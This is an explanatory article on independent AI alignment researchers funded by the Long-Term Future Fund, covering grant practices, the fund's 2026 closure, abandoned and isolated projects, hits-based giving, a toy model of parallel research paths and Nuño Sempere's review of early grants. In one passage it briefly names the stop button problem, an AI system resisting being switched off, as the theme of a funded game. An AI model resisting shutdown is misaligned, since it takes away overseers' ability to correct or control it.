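# Unfinished projects, isolation and drift among independent alignment researchers

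## Grants to individual alignment researchers and the four outcomes at issue

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and keep doing so even if they become more capable than the people checking them. Some of the work is experimental. Interpretability researchers, for instance, try to work out what the internal components of a trained language model do. Other work is closer to mathematics or philosophy, such as attempts to define precisely what it means for a system to have a goal. AI companies, universities and nonprofit organizations employ many alignment researchers. Others, usually called independent researchers, work alone on grants or savings, without an employer, a supervisor or an assigned team.

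That way of working depends on funders who will pay a person directly. The main one has been the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which began in 2017 as part of EA Funds. EA Funds was the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity at the center of a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to do as much good as possible. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal (2023), who had chaired the LTFF since 2021, recalled that it was among the first grantmakers to make small grants to individuals. When the fund closed in 2026, EA Funds reported that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each.

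### From application to publication

John Wentworth, an independent researcher whom the LTFF funded several times, described his working life in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. Each grant application took him about a day to write, and decisions typically took about a month. He set his own research agenda, expected to earn about $90,000 that year, and published most of his work on the discussion site LessWrong. He also pointed out that being "independent" meant being self-employed. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* advertises an application form that takes less than an hour, for grants of $1,000 to $500,000.

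The LTFF's fund managers, most of whom worked a few hours a week alongside other jobs, then decided on applications. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how they set the amount. The manager handling an application estimated what the person would earn for similar work in industry, and commonly offered about 70% of that. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, wanted stipends high enough to keep talented people from leaving for industry but low enough to deter applicants who were counting on light supervision. The fund generally expected grantees to work full-time, but did not provide health insurance, an office or operations support. Unless a researcher had arranged for a mentor, nobody checked on the work from week to week.

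Results usually appear on LessWrong or its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, where members can promote LessWrong posts they think belong there. Under the Forum's submission rules, a non-member's post goes up on LessWrong immediately, and the Forum decides within three days whether to accept it too. That is enough time to judge whether a post fits the site, but seldom enough to check a long proof.

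Two grants in the fund's May 2023 to March 2024 report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, give an idea of the usual size. Sviatoslav Chalnev received $35,000 for six months of independent interpretability research and work on open-source tools. Nicky Pochinkov received $71,695 for twelve months to study whether a language model's abilities are located in separable parts and how to model its goals and long-term behavior. Pochinkov planned to publish the results on LessWrong. Established researchers could receive much more. Wentworth's one-year grant in January 2024 was $200,000.

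The 820 grants went to fewer than 820 independent researchers, because some people received several and many grants to individuals paid for a degree, self-study, or extra months after a mentored training program. Much of the money went to work unrelated to AI. In the second half of 2021 alone, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported $250,000 for a biology degree, $50,000 for a campaign to change how American cities vote, and $27,000 for a study of which islands could survive a catastrophe that blocked out the sun. The fund's overall record is therefore a poor guide to how its solo alignment projects turned out.

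### Payout reports and progress reports

A payout report is a funder's public list of its grants, with reasons for making them. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), Adam Gleave, then an LTFF manager, wrote a careful, candid entry on a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi, who had recently finished a PhD in distributed computing and wanted to spend a year on independent alignment research. Gleave praised Shimi's existing literature review but worried that his earlier papers had attracted few citations. He applied "a fairly high bar" to long independent projects because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. In this case he was reassured by Shimi's research training, about an hour a week of informal mentorship from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, and Shimi's wish to find a job at an organization eventually. Because the entry explained a decision to fund the year ahead, it could not report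 how that year went, and most entries in payout reports have the same limit.

A progress report is the grantee's own account to the funder of what they did with the money. CEA required one from every grantee as part of its due diligence. These reports usually stay private, but Zhang and colleagues drew on one from Gabriel Mukobi, who had received $40,680 toward a master's degree at Stanford. He reported several new publications and offers from four of the six PhD programs he had applied to. His report is weak evidence about people working alone, because the grant paid for a place at a university and Linchuan Zhang had picked it out as one of the interesting ones.

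The managers did not study most results closely. They evaluated past work in detail when a grantee applied for renewal, and otherwise looked back informally, mainly at grants that had been controversial or seemed to have gone unusually well or badly. They thought many grants were too small to justify more than that. A researcher who quietly gave up and never applied again was therefore among the least likely to have their work reviewed.

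As the fund grew, it also published less about each grant. It made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, and Bergal stopped requiring detailed payout reports because the managers could barely keep up with applications. A public database of grants replaced the reports for a time. She also pushed to let grantees opt out of public reporting. In announcing that change, EA Funds said that some people had not been applying at all, and that there were good reasons to want privacy, such as worry about future job prospects or a request for mental health support. Several donors objected, and one feared that donations would disappear into "mysterious black holes". Between January 2022 and April 2023, grants without a public report made up 11% of the funding that the managers recommended. In the next eleven months, 13 grantees asked for no public report and another 25 asked for anonymity,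 which leaves outsiders without a name to search for if they want to check whether a project produced anything.

### The closure of the fund

Caleb Parikh, the LTFF's last chair, announced its closure in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) dates both his post and the announcement of a successor fund to 11 August 2026.

Parikh, who stressed that he spoke for himself, gave several reasons. In 2017 hardly anyone else made grants in AI safety, but by 2026 other funders were running large programs for technical research and career changes. He doubted that spending more hours evaluating applications would do much to help the field spend the billions of dollars he expected to arrive, and he and his colleagues had other work that they thought more valuable. For legal reasons, grants to individuals, for-profit companies and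 projects close to policy advocacy also took a disproportionate amount of time and created risk for CEA, and Parikh had been narrowing what he would consider as a result. He did not cite disappointing results from solo researchers, and he mentioned grants to individuals as an example of the unusual, legally awkward grants that had often excited him most.

Parikh and his colleagues planned to direct roughly three-quarters of the remaining $3.7 million or so themselves to existing applicants and other projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, a new platform for funders that Habryka had started. The rest was to be a seed grant for the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) put the LTFF's final grant round in late 2026.

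The new fund, by contrast, mainly aims to help new organizations start. EA Funds argued in the launch announcement that the field already had plenty of fellowships, courses and training grants, but too few organizations able to hire the people they developed. Individuals can still apply at any time, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The team expects most grants to return little or nothing and a few big successes to make up for the rest, an approach known as hits-based giving. It has also promised quarterly public reports that include some assessment of impact. If those assessments cover disappointing grants as well as good ones, they will supply much of what the LTFF's payout reports left out.

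### The four outcomes

When people worry about independent alignment research, they tend to have one of four things in mind.

Abandonment without a write-up happens when a researcher stops a project and leaves no public record of what they tried and found. A short post explaining that an idea did not work counts as a write-up, so this category does not include every failed project. Isolation means working for long periods without colleagues or criticism, though good work sometimes comes out of it. Drift happens when a research agenda gradually moves away from questions and methods that other researchers can evaluate. The agenda may still be correct, but few people can tell. Unreviewed errors are mistakes that stay in the work because feedback comes slowly or never. Researchers who post on a forum depend on whoever happens to read closely and comment. *An Alignment Journal* sets out plans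 for a peer-reviewed journal devoted to the field.

An invented case shows how one of these outcomes can lead to another. Ines, a programmer, wins a six-month stipend to study how small language models represent plans. No other alignment researcher lives in her town, and after the first few weeks nobody reads her drafts. She is isolated, but her research is still sound. In the second month she posts a proof that a certain measurement detects planning. One step is false, but readers upvote the post without working through the algebra, so the error goes uncorrected. Ines builds three more posts on the result and coins so many new terms that people who followed the first post can no longer judge the fourth. Her agenda has drifted. In the fifth month she begins an experiment to test the theory, gets nonsensical results, and traces them to the false step. By then the stipend is nearly gone. She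 takes a software job, leaving the experiment unfinished and its notes on her laptop. The proof stays online without a correction, and others may build on it.

None of these steps makes the next inevitable. A weekly call with a competent colleague might have caught the mistake before Ines built anything on it, but she could still have run out of money later and left some other project without a write-up. She could also have worked alone for the whole six months and then posted a clear account of why the experiment failed. Working with others does not rule out the other problems either. Five people in one office can drift together, using a vocabulary that nobody outside the office shares.

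## Three views of why solo projects fail

Most people who fund, do or criticize independent alignment research accept that many solo projects produce little, but they disagree about why. Some blame the working conditions, and think the same person would have done better with colleagues and a supervisor. Funders tend to see disappointing grants as an expected result of backing unproven people and ideas. Others, including some prominent researchers, think it is healthy for people in a young field to try many different directions, even if most turn out to be wrong.

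### Working alone as the cause

Wentworth ended *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* by calling independent research an awesome job. One commenter argued for staying in academia or industry instead, partly because jobs there offer more financial stability. The commenter wrote that universities and companies also set a high bar, so researchers who publish at a good conference and collect citations know that their work is getting somewhere. The commenter added that good research takes longer alone, because a sense of what will work develops slowly and a supervisor makes everything easier. The commenter conceded that alignment is short of supervisors, and suggested finding a good one in a neighboring subject who was happy for the student to work on safety.

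An obvious objection is that alignment is preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on its basic questions, methods or standards of success, so a conference may be bad at recognizing good work. The commenter anticipated this and replied that people should try to make the field paradigmatic by solving concrete technical problems, and that they risked spending too long on research agendas without getting much done. As evidence, the commenter offered an anecdote about well-known researchers in another field who stayed away from AI safety because they found it hard to measure progress there.

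*Some advice on independent research* was written by a PhD student who had spent about a year on independent projects alongside the degree. The author guessed that a typical funded project goes roughly as follows. Someone excited about alignment proposes an idea, and a funder with general knowledge of the field finds it plausible. The researcher makes some progress, then hits obstacles that turn out to be worse than they looked, and reduces the project's scope to get around them. The smaller project is still too ambitious, so the researcher narrows it to a subquestion. When the grant is nearly over, they publish what they have, get some kind comments, feel dissatisfied and move on to other things.

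A supervisor might have told this person in the second month to drop the project. Someone working alone has to make that decision without prompting, and the author thought people often make it too late. Finding a collaborator, setting deadlines and asking for criticism also take active effort, and someone working alone may feel too junior to ask. This explanation is plausible, but the sequence of events is the author's guess at the usual pattern, and the author's own experience of independent research had been great.

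LTFF managers had similar worries. The EA Forum's entry on *Independent research* quotes a payout report in which Daniel Eth said the largest pitfall for people who work independently for a long time is becoming detached from a field's actual concerns. He also worried that they generally lack feedback on particular projects and on their skills. Eth did not regard detachment as inevitable, since he was explaining why he thought one grantee had avoided it.

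Publishing on a forum does not guarantee feedback. In the replies to Wentworth's guide, a 50-year-old independent researcher agreed that alignment needed more people like himself but warned newcomers that good new ideas might attract little interest on LessWrong. He thought it was fair to describe the site as a hangout for people who prefer particular problems and styles of work. Wentworth wrote that experienced researchers ignore most posts they do not find promising, and advised people to message these researchers and ask for comments.

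Solo researchers are not a random sample of researchers, which makes it hard to blame their failures on solitude. *Some advice on independent research* describes an apparent paradox in which existing institutions often want to hire the people who can construct a good agenda and carry it out, while those who cannot yet do so will probably struggle alone. If the strongest candidates take jobs, independent researchers will do worse on average even if working alone does no harm. The author listed exceptions, including people whose agenda no organization wants to pursue, people who want part-time work, and good candidates for whom there are not enough positions. One commenter had become independent because he would not move to another city and few organizations at the time hired remote workers.

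Colleagues and supervisors can also point people in the wrong direction. A seventh-year PhD student who replied to Wentworth was finishing a thesis "highly unlikely to be applicable to AI alignment", despite vague ambitions to work in the field. Some defenders of independent work make a similar argument about AI companies. They say an organization gets more reliable output from the people it hires, but partly by moving them to ordinary engineering when they stop making progress on a hard problem. On this view, the solo researcher who produces nothing and the employee who produces a competent paper on something else have both failed to do the alignment research they set out to do, but only the solo researcher's failure is visible.

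For years, the academic alternative was also harder to pursue. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalled that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as very fringe. In the same article, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, says safety research is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Advice to find a supervisor is easier to follow than it was when the LTFF began.

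### Failure as the price of risky grants

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, explained the reasoning behind hits-based giving by comparing two $1 million grants. The first is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the second has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Multiplying each result by its probability gives 500 deaths prevented in both cases, so a funder who cares only about the expected total should be indifferent. If the 10% chance were of preventing 6,000 deaths, that funder should choose the second grant, even though it would probably accomplish nothing.

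Open Philanthropy was therefore open to work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and cited philanthropic successes large enough to make up for many failures. One was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution. These examples show that such successes happen, but not how often, because a list of famous successes leaves out the failures. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this problem in a footnote.

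A funder who thinks this way will not find a run of failed projects very alarming. If each grant independently has a 10% chance of becoming a hit, ten grants will produce no hits about 35% of the time. But a much worse funder can give the same explanation. If the true chance is 2% per grant, ten grants will produce no hits about 82% of the time, so an observer who sees only ten failures can't be confident which kind of funder made the grants.

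EA Funds applied the same reasoning to the Transformative AI Fund, and told donors that anyone unwilling to see most grants return little might have a good reason not to give. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the LTFF leaned toward funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, because it thought individual enthusiasm was better than consensus at finding big successes. Wentworth described a similar standard in the discussion under his guide. He and Hubinger had very different views of what mattered most in alignment, and guessed that they would rank applications differently but mostly agree on which ones deserved any money. A project only had to be valuable on some plausible view, even one they thought was probably wrong. He added that this made sense because money was abundant at the time.

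Hits-based giving accepts only some kinds of failure. Coefficient Giving's current policy, *Hits-Based Giving*, treats scientific projects that "stall or are never completed" as part of pursuing large successes. But the foundation also tries to fund only people with clear goals and legible outputs, and declines a project if it is unsure what success would look like. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and considers this a practical reason to lean toward safer grants. The policy anticipates that a solo project may test a risky idea and report that it was wrong, but tries to screen out projects that nobody could have recognized as successes.

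Many independent researchers are also beginners, and beginners have bad ideas. A commenter whom Wentworth calls Steve took up alignment as a hobby in 2019 while working in industry. He wrote in reply to the guide that his first original ideas "turned out to be bad". He blogged about different ones for about a year, then applied to the LTFF, which rejected him but advised him on what was missing. Another funder that had seen the application then made him an offer. Anyone judging him on his first ideas would have counted him as a failed solo researcher. *Some advice on independent research* urges people to decide whether they want to produce a result or acquire skills, since a grant that yields no finding may still have prepared someone for a job.

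### Wentworth's case for autonomy

In his guide, Wentworth argued that alignment was especially well suited to independent research, which he did not present as a fallback for people nobody would employ. Researchers lacked answers and, in his view, the right way to frame the questions, so he thought the field needed people who were not committed to the strategies of senior researchers and existing organizations. He quoted the historian of science Thomas Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations".

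Wentworth said that without a shared framework, a researcher has to spend a lot of effort explaining why a problem matters and why the chosen tools might solve it, both to get paid and to get useful comments. He recommended reading widely enough to know which strategies had already failed. He also passed on a warning from Adam Shimi that people who try to take a new direction usually end up taking the most obvious one. To avoid this, he suggested using knowledge that others in the field lacked, as he did with systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics.

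This argument supports letting people choose their own problems, and it is compatible with most of the advice about getting feedback because a researcher can set an agenda alone and still talk to a competent critic every week. Wentworth was also writing for a narrow audience of people who already had strong technical skills, probably at graduate level, and wanted to choose their own direction. Some readers were less sure of themselves. One worried about people who long for the imagined lifestyle of an independent researcher, as he once had, and urged them to look after their finances and have a fallback plan.

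### Logan Smith's grant

The LTFF's report on Logan Smith is a good test case for what a hit might look like. Linchuan Zhang and colleagues wrote that the fund had supported Smith for two years at $40,000 every six months, a total of $160,000. The grant's stated purpose was to create language-model tools that would help alignment researchers by giving feedback and generating content. But the work Zhang went on to praise was on sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that re-express a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features, many of which people can interpret.

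Smith and his collaborators used the method to find interpretable features in language models. The LTFF also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the resulting paper. Anthropic published similar work around the same time. Zhang, who said he was not an expert, thought the independent work and Anthropic's were together some of the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. He also believed Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the LTFF had funded to study sparse autoencoders.

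A senior figure in technical AI safety read a private draft of this account and strongly objected. They thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on it, and that the independent work did not settle the matter. Zhang published the objection. He found it plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and said he lacked the technical knowledge to judge it.

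Even on Zhang's more favorable reading, the case gives limited support to hits-based giving. Anthropic was working on the same idea, so much of the benefit might have arrived without the grant. The report does not mention what happened to the language-model tools. Smith may have sensibly changed direction, which flexible funding should allow. The published purpose may also have been out of date, since, according to Zhang and colleagues, these descriptions usually come from the application and managers only occasionally adjust them. An outsider who searched for the promised tools might have recorded the project as abandoned, while someone who looked up Smith's publications would have counted it as a success.

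The grant also doesn't show what people can do in isolation, because Smith was part of a team. Zhang chose it as one of a handful of highlighted grants, and warned in a footnote that these were probably unrepresentative of the average. The dispute does show how hard it is for a funder to recognize a hit, even afterward. When EA Funds closed the LTFF, Caleb Parikh made the related point that grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply without many years of experience in it, which makes it hard to develop conviction about promising ideas that others overlook.

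### Why researchers scatter

Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the best alignment researchers do not "stack". Highly skilled people stack, in his sense, if quadrupling their team lets it finish in about a quarter of the time, and he saw nothing like this in alignment. In his view, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had research programs that did not help each other. Adding Wentworth did not really speed up either of them, adding Shimi did not speed up the other three, and Vanessa Kosoy was working on something different.

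Soares's explanation was that the space of possible approaches is enormous and most people cannot make progress without an intuition to guide them. Good intuitions about alignment are rare, and two people who have them probably won't have the same one, so each newcomer able to lead research takes a new direction. He had tried several ways to get such people to work together on one program, and all had failed. He considered the scattering "fine and healthy" and thought fields often grew this way, with later generations following whichever pioneers had found something good.

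*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* adds a reason why the people who scatter might also end up isolated. The most important problems tend to be illegible, meaning that others have trouble seeing what the problem is or why the work matters. Researchers who choose such problems will have a harder time finding money, mentors and collaborators. If so, some of the link between isolation and meager results exists because difficult problems cause both. But a confused agenda is also illegible, and its author will have just as few collaborators.

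In the discussion that followed, one researcher disputed that the nature of the problem explains the scattering, and blamed it partly on the culture of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people enjoy reinventing ideas and readers reward them for it. An academic journal would require the same people to build on earlier work before it published them. This factual disagreement matters to funders, who can change incentives but cannot make the space of ideas smaller.

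Soares's examples concern research agendas rather than employment. Yudkowsky and Christiano both founded organizations, so a researcher can have a salary and colleagues and still pursue an agenda that no other leading researcher shares. Soares thought research partners and operational support might make such a researcher about twice as fast, but he feared that recruiting more people beyond that would do little to bring a solution closer.

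### A model with paths of different lengths

Soares illustrated the fear with what he called a crappy toy model. In the model, every leading researcher has a vision that will eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study along that path. The first solution then arrives 30 years after the first person starts, no matter how many others join.

He immediately conceded that real paths have different lengths, and that adding people therefore helps at least a little. How much it helps depends on how different the lengths are. Suppose that every path still succeeds but that each takes anywhere from 10 to 50 years, with every length in that range equally likely. The average is still 30. If *n* researchers start together on separate paths, the chance that none has finished after *t* years, for *t* between 10 and 50, is ((50 − *t*)/40) multiplied by itself *n* times. Adding up those chances over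 the 40-year range gives 40/(*n* + 1), and the 10 years that everyone must spend come on top:

Expected years to the first success = 10 + 40/(*n* + 1)

The same result follows without the algebra. If *n* points fall at random on a 40-year line, they divide it into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length. The first success comes at the end of the first gap.

The formula gives 30 years for one researcher, 18 for four, and 14 for nine. In the discussion of Soares's argument, a reader proposed a more optimistic model, in which a breakthrough is equally likely at every moment and takes one researcher 30 years on average. The expected wait for *n* researchers working separately is then 30/*n* years, the same as if they all worked together on one project.

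| Researchers | Every path takes 30 years | Paths take 10 to 50 years | Breakthrough equally likely at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 30 | 14 | 3.3 |
| 39 | 30 | 11 | 0.8 |

The last column shows how much the wait depends on the minimum. With 39 researchers, the optimistic model predicts a solution to alignment in about nine months, which is hard to believe if anyone has to learn or build something first. With a 10-year minimum, the wait can't fall below 10 years however many people join, and going from nine researchers to 39 shortens it by only three years. Soares was right that some of the time has to pass in sequence, but he was too pessimistic about the rest if lengths really vary this much. If they ran only from 28 to 32 years, nine researchers would still wait 28.4 years on average.

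The result also holds only if the path lengths are independent. If all the paths are slow for the same reason, such as a missing piece of mathematics, extra researchers will all get stuck at the same place. As Shimi's warning implies, nine people who each believe they have found a new direction, but have all found the obvious one, may be following only two or three paths. The researchers must start at the same time too, because someone who starts 15 years late will finish first only if their path is more than 15 years shorter.

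The assumption that every path succeeds is the least realistic, and dropping it changes the results most. Suppose only one path in ten leads to a solution, and the ones that do still take 10 to 50 years. A single researcher then has a 10% chance of ever succeeding, while with nine researchers the chance that at least one succeeds is 61%. But when somebody does succeed, the average wait is about 27 years, because usually only one of the nine paths works. Under these conditions, adding researchers mainly raises the chance of finding a solution and does little to bring it forward.

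The model can also include the argument about working conditions. If Soares was right that good support could double one person's speed, a single supported researcher would need 15 years on average, only slightly more than the 14 that nine unsupported researchers would need. Nine supported researchers would need seven. A funder could therefore let researchers pursue separate directions and still pay for colleagues and critics who would help each of them work faster.

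### Facts that would separate the explanations

All three explanations predict many failed projects, so counting failures cannot show which is right. To show that solitude is to blame, one would have to compare people of similar ability working on similar problems, some alone and some with colleagues. If the difference in failure rates disappeared after controlling for experience and problem difficulty, selection would be the better explanation. It would also help to know whether the same researchers did better after finding a collaborator.

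Hits-based giving depends on how often hits come and how large they are. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed studying this for Open Philanthropy's grants, and its author offered $1,500 for someone to do the study. Answering the same question for independent alignment research would require a list of every grant, including the unremarkable ones, and judges with enough technical knowledge to settle disputes like the one over Smith. Coefficient Giving has its staff forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts over time. Publishing such forecasts would let outsiders distinguish a funder that had expected nine in ten grants to fail from one that had expected five in ten to fail.

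The case for scattering depends partly on whether later researchers learn from the paths that fail. Soares suggested that a workable path might be visible only to people who had grown up with the partial successes and failures of earlier paths. That can happen only if the earlier researchers leave a record. If someone spends two years on a dead end and the notes stay on a laptop, the next person may spend two years finding out the same thing. Sharing an explanation of why the approach failed would save some of that time.

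## How many funded projects end with little to show

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many independent alignment projects produce little or nothing. The nearest substitute is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, a 2021 review of LTFF grants from November 2018 and April 2019. Of the 23 grants he rated, six had fallen short of expectations and another six had too little information for him to judge. Most of the 23 did not pay individuals to do alignment research. The LTFF seldom reported results itself, so even less is known about later years.

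### Sempere's review of early grants

Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and drew what conclusions he could. All the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He wanted 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time, and he consulted few other people. He worked from the fund's published reasons for each grant and never saw the applications. In reply to readers, he said he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose the fund gave for it, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

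Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested the review, was a grantee in both rounds. Sempere also avoided rating people who had told him personal things without expecting that he might later evaluate them.

| Sempere's rating | Grants | Funding | Share of grants | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | $178,500 | 26% | 22% |
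| Met expectations | 5 | $147,250 | 22% | 18% |
| Fell somewhat short | 3 | $80,000 | 13% | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% | 13% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | $287,900 | 26% | 36% |
| All rated grants | 23 | $803,650 | | |

Eleven grants met or beat expectations. The share that fell short is 26% if all six grants with very little information succeeded, and 52% if none did. By funding, the range is 24% to 59%. It is wider because those six grants averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others, although one big grant could account for the higher average. If the five excluded grants are also treated as unknown, the range is 21% to 61% of all 28 grants.

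If the unknowns are left out, six of the remaining 17 grants, or 35%, fell short. That rate holds for the whole group only if the grants with little information failed about as often as the rest. Sempere was at first inclined to assume they had done worse, but when he followed up on some of them, he found that a few silent grantees had produced "illegible, unpublished or merely hard to find outputs". He didn't say how many, so the table can't be corrected for them, but his finding shows that failing to find a project's outputs doesn't prove it had none.

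Even if he had rated every grant correctly, 23 grants would be too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. With six failures out of 23, a rough 95% confidence interval for the long-run failure rate of grants of the same kind is about 13% to 46%. If the six unknowns had failed too, the interval would be 33% to 71%.

Sempere described the outcome as a "30 to 40% success rate", but his table shows 48% by number and about 40% by funding, and he did not explain the difference. Including the five excluded grants in the total would lower the figures to 39% by number and 33% by funding, which would fit his description, but he never evaluated those five. With either total, at least half of the remainder consists of grants for which information is missing, so the other 60 to 70% can't all be counted as failures.

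He found the result intuitively disappointing but added that the fund might have been taking the right amount of risk. One reader instead wondered whether such a positive record meant the LTFF was taking too little risk. The ratings can't resolve this because they measure each grant against expectations, not by how much it achieved. A small workshop that went slightly better than planned gets the same rating as a research breakthrough. One grant could have produced nearly all the portfolio's value and the table would look the same, yet that grant is what matters to someone who believes in hits-based giving.

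The ratings also don't correspond to the outcomes that people worry about in independent research. A grantee could have abandoned a project without a write-up but done something else of similar value. Another could have published exactly what they promised, but with an error that no search would reveal.

Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants, neither of them for research. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, received $39,000. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this grant as more successful than expected, but he could not tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or a donor. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community hub in Moscow. He told Sempere that the money had kept the hub going until it became financially independent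 in 2020, and Sempere rated the grant as performing as expected.

He kept the other ratings private because he thought most grantees had probably taken sensible risks and a bad public review could hurt people, particularly if it was wrong. He shared the full version with some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. His caution seems right given how little time he spent on each person, but it means outsiders can't check the ratings or count the alignment researchers separately.

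### Solo alignment research in the sample

The LTFF's announcements make it possible to work out roughly how many such researchers there were. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) lists five grants totaling $95,500, and none of them paid an individual to do alignment research. The money went to a summer school, a forecasting community, an informal conference and two established organizations. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants totaling $875,150, plus two that the managers recommended but private donors ended up paying for. That makes 28, the same number as Sempere's 23 ratings and five exclusions, so he probably counted the two privately funded ones as well. (The dollar totals still differ by $20,000.)

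Three of the April grantees received $30,000 each for what Alex Zhu, one of the managers at the time, described as independent "deconfusion" research, which tries to make vague concepts in AI safety clear enough to reason with. Nikhil Kunapuli planned to study how organisms and ecosystems explore new possibilities without destroying themselves. Anand Srinivasan hoped to develop a framework for proving what a particular AI system can and cannot represent. David Girardo was working on the basic concepts needed to describe hierarchies of abstractions.

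A looser definition would add four more people. Alex Turner was a PhD student who wanted more time for alignment research, and Orpheus Lummis was studying machine learning and AI safety before applying for a PhD. Tegan McCaslin wanted to research AI forecasting and strategy, and Connor Flexman was doing independent research with a collaborator. The seven grants total $180,000 and make up a quarter of the 28.

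Sempere did not publish a rating for any of the seven, but he wrote that individuals pursuing research had mostly done well in ways he could see, and that those who had not seemed to have less well-defined plans. He wondered whether he was calling those plans vague because he knew how they had turned out. This is the review's most direct evidence about people doing research on their own, and it is encouraging. But he gave no numbers, and "research" includes subjects other than alignment.

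Failure counts would not have helped much, because there were so few projects. If one of the three deconfusion projects had fallen short, the 95% interval for the underlying failure rate would run from 6% to 79%. With two out of seven, it would run from 8% to 64%.

Zhu also wrote that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would assess all three people's work. An opinion from someone who understood the mathematics would be worth much more than a quick web search, but a search would not have found the researchers' assessment if they gave it privately.

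Across the whole sample, Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seemed to have done significantly better. He thought this suggested a system in which people first work for free, show they can do the work and get paid later, though he added that this has tradeoffs. The pattern also suggests that differences between people explain some of the variation in results, as one would expect if weaker or less experienced candidates are more likely to struggle alone.

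The early rounds may not tell us much about later ones. Readers pointed out to Sempere that the fund had already changed a lot by 2021. In November 2018 it received more than 50 applications from smaller projects and funded three of them, after a rushed process that left promising applications unexamined. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that it accepted about 37% of applications and paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. A fund that accepts a larger share of applicants might have more failures, unless the applicants have also improved. Sempere's review can't show which happened.

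### A complaint about unpublished researchers

Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, pointed out that EA Funds published payout reports but no reports on outcomes, and searched the grants database to see what had happened to some projects. The main example was a $100,000 grant in 2022 for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of designing an AI system that won't resist being switched off. The manager who evaluated the grant replied that the developer did not seem to have done very much with it. The manager added that the game might still come out, but that the grant looked bad in retrospect.

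Nicolae also mentioned "numerous other cases", including independent researchers whose proposals had not yet led to published papers. It is unclear how many cases this covers. One commenter asked for an analysis of a fair sample, since it is easy to find embarrassing examples among hundreds of speculative grants.

Published papers are also a poor test of whether these grants worked. Some grantees, like Nicky Pochinkov, planned from the start to post their results on LessWrong. Other grants pay for training. Zhang and colleagues record one case in which the LTFF paid someone for two months to find out whether they were suited to technical alignment research, with a written reflection on the process as the planned output. If that person had decided against a research career and explained why, the grant would have succeeded without producing a paper.

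If only formal publications count, a grant can appear to have nothing to show even when anyone can read its results. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn research already on LessWrong into papers suitable for an academic audience. The research was about steering a language model by adding numbers to its internal activity as it runs, and the fund's managers thought it was of high quality. By the time of the payout report, two preprints were available, but Zhang believed that no conference or journal had formally published either.

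Still, Nicolae had found a real gap, since the public usually can't find out why a researcher who promised a paper published neither a paper nor a post. Another participant in the discussion accepted that research might end without output under a hits-based approach, but thought people paid to produce videos or games should nearly always produce them. Even on this more forgiving view, donors would need to know how often research grants end without output.

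Caleb Parikh asked whether Nicolae had kept a record of the disappointing grants. He wanted to compare it with the fund's internal progress reports, and said a large mismatch might mean the fund should put more effort into explaining why it considered the grants valuable. He did not say how many of the independent researchers had produced something.

Parikh agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations of its past grants. He wrote that it had already commissioned some but had been "unhappy with the results", and didn't say why. The evaluator may have done a poor job, or the conclusions may have been unwelcome, but he also wrote that he was looking for better solutions, which suggests a problem with the method. He thought evaluation should be a priority for the following six months and listed technical AI safety first among the areas worth examining, broken down by type of research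 or by assumptions about AI. EA Funds does not appear to have published such an evaluation before the LTFF closed two years later.

### What the fund knew privately

The fund had more information than it published. In the discussion under *Review of Past Grants*, a team member said that grantees submit progress reports every six months. Grantees also often asked about using the money for something else, or about returning it when they felt they had underperformed or wanted to stop early. So some people told their funder about abandoned projects without necessarily telling anyone else.

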